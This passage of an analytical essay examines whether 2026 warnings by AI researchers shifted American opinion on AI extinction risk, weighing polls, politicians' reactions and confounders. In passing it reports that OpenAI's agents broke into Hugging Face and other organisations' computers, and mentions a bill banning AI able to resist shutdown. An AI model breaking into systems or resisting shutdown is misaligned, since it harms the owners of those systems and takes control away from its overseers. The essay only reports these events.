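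YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the longest comparison on extinction itself. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of warnings, so the warnings can explain the difference only if liberals responded to them and conservatives didn't. Liberals may have found the speakers more credible than conservatives did, or may have grown suspicious of an industry that President Trump supports.

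CBS had also polled Americans in May, but the results reported by CBS News (2026) covered jobs, companies' motives and whether government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. They cannot serve as a baseline for September's finding that most people worry about AI models acting on their own.

Most people already supported slowing AI down before Coxon resigned, so the warnings of September 2026 can't have created that majority. In 2023, 72% wanted a slowdown. In a 2025 poll, 77% said companies should take their time and get AI right, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), though the alternative in that poll was to rush and make mistakes, which few people would choose.

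### What politicians did and said

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill the week before Coxon resigned, so his posts didn't prompt it. According to Common Dreams, the bill would ban AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist attempts to shut it down. It would also halt work on other advanced AI until a new federal body sets safety rules.

Coxon and his colleagues gave Sanders new material. The day after the resignation, Sanders wrote that the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". William Lawrence, the House candidate who thought even a 5% chance of disaster was too high, adopted Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives". Neither statement included Hubinger's percentage.

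Something similar had happened at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman's warning had caught Blumenthal's attention and was already clear about what was under threat, so more precise wording might not have prevented this interpretation.

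These examples are too few to show how legislators generally use warnings. The House was in recess until November, so its members had little chance to discuss the September posts in hearings. A better study would collect every mention of AI by members of Congress in the months before and after September 8, and have coders record whether each one cited a fear, a probability or an incident.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) says that warnings from current and former Anthropic employees prompted the essay. They may have, since several of those employees worked for him. But he had himself been warning the public for years, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

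Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and he called warnings about AI a "hoax". If he meant that the people giving the warnings were insincere, about half the country disagreed with him. The argument about China depends on an estimate of the risk as much as Hubinger's warning does, because staying ahead is worth much less if the resulting AI is likely to destroy the country that builds it.

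Trump did take some action on the issue. On September 19, he announced plans for a government AI force, and on October 4, as Gizmodo reported, he chose his director of national intelligence to lead it. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that several leading developers and the White House concluded a voluntary accord on September 29 that asks for internal and external reviews. The accord came three weeks after Coxon's posts, but it contains no pause, and the companies may have preferred it to a law. Members of both parties had proposed laws, but Pointer thought none was likely to advance soon. In Europe, Ursula von der Leyen announced talks with leading laboratories and international work on testing models.

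### Why these events can't isolate tone or numbers

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and similar incidents involving companies, research institutions and government agencies became public in the following weeks. Most participants in Engagious's August focus groups hadn't heard of the break-in, so many Americans may have learned of it only when journalists explained why Coxon and Hubinger were worried. A poll can't separate those Americans' reaction to the warning from their reaction to the break-in.

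The companies' own decisions may also have worried the public. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in late September that the company had paused training of its latest models. OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. People have reason to worry when a company gives up revenue because it doesn't trust its own product, however the warnings are worded.

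The midterm elections on November 3 complicate matters further. Two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres, whose noise bothers neighbours. According to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, AI and data centres became important subjects in the races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan, and some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the White House. In April, Americans trusted the two parties about equally on AI, but by October they preferred Democrats by 26% to 19%. Some people who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI is bad for society may have been thinking of a data centre being built near them.

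Even people who mention extinction may not have got the idea from a researcher. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. When he talked about machines killing everyone, he cited the film *Terminator*. He also expressed low efficacy, saying he had no way to control what happened.

Heavy coverage reached even people who had not read the original posts. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Those people could have read Coxon's fear, Hubinger's percentage, the details of the break-in and a sceptic's reply in one article.

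With so many causes, even the direction of the warnings' effect is uncertain. If the three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was real, the warnings might have produced all of it, or the incidents might have added six points while the warnings, which some people took for marketing, removed three. The lack of change in Quinnipiac's polling is just as hard to interpret, because opposite effects can cancel out.

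Even if researchers could prove that the warnings had caused the whole rise, they couldn't tell whether fear or the number was responsible, because many people got both at once. Comparing 2026 with 2023 doesn't help much either. The 2023 statement was calm and gave no probability, while the 2026 warnings were often emotional and some gave numbers. If the later warnings got a bigger response, the cause might be the tone, the numbers, or changes in AI itself, which over those three years became far more capable and started breaking into other companies' computers.

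If a survey happened to be under way when Coxon posted, pollsters could remove some of these confounders by comparing people interviewed just before September 8 with people interviewed just after. Elections and data centres would hardly have changed in those few days. With 750 people in each group, a difference of about five points would be hard to put down to chance. The comparison would work only if similar people answered early and late. It would also measure the combined effect of the posts, replies and coverage, so it could show that the warnings changed opinion but not whether Hubinger should have left out his 10%.
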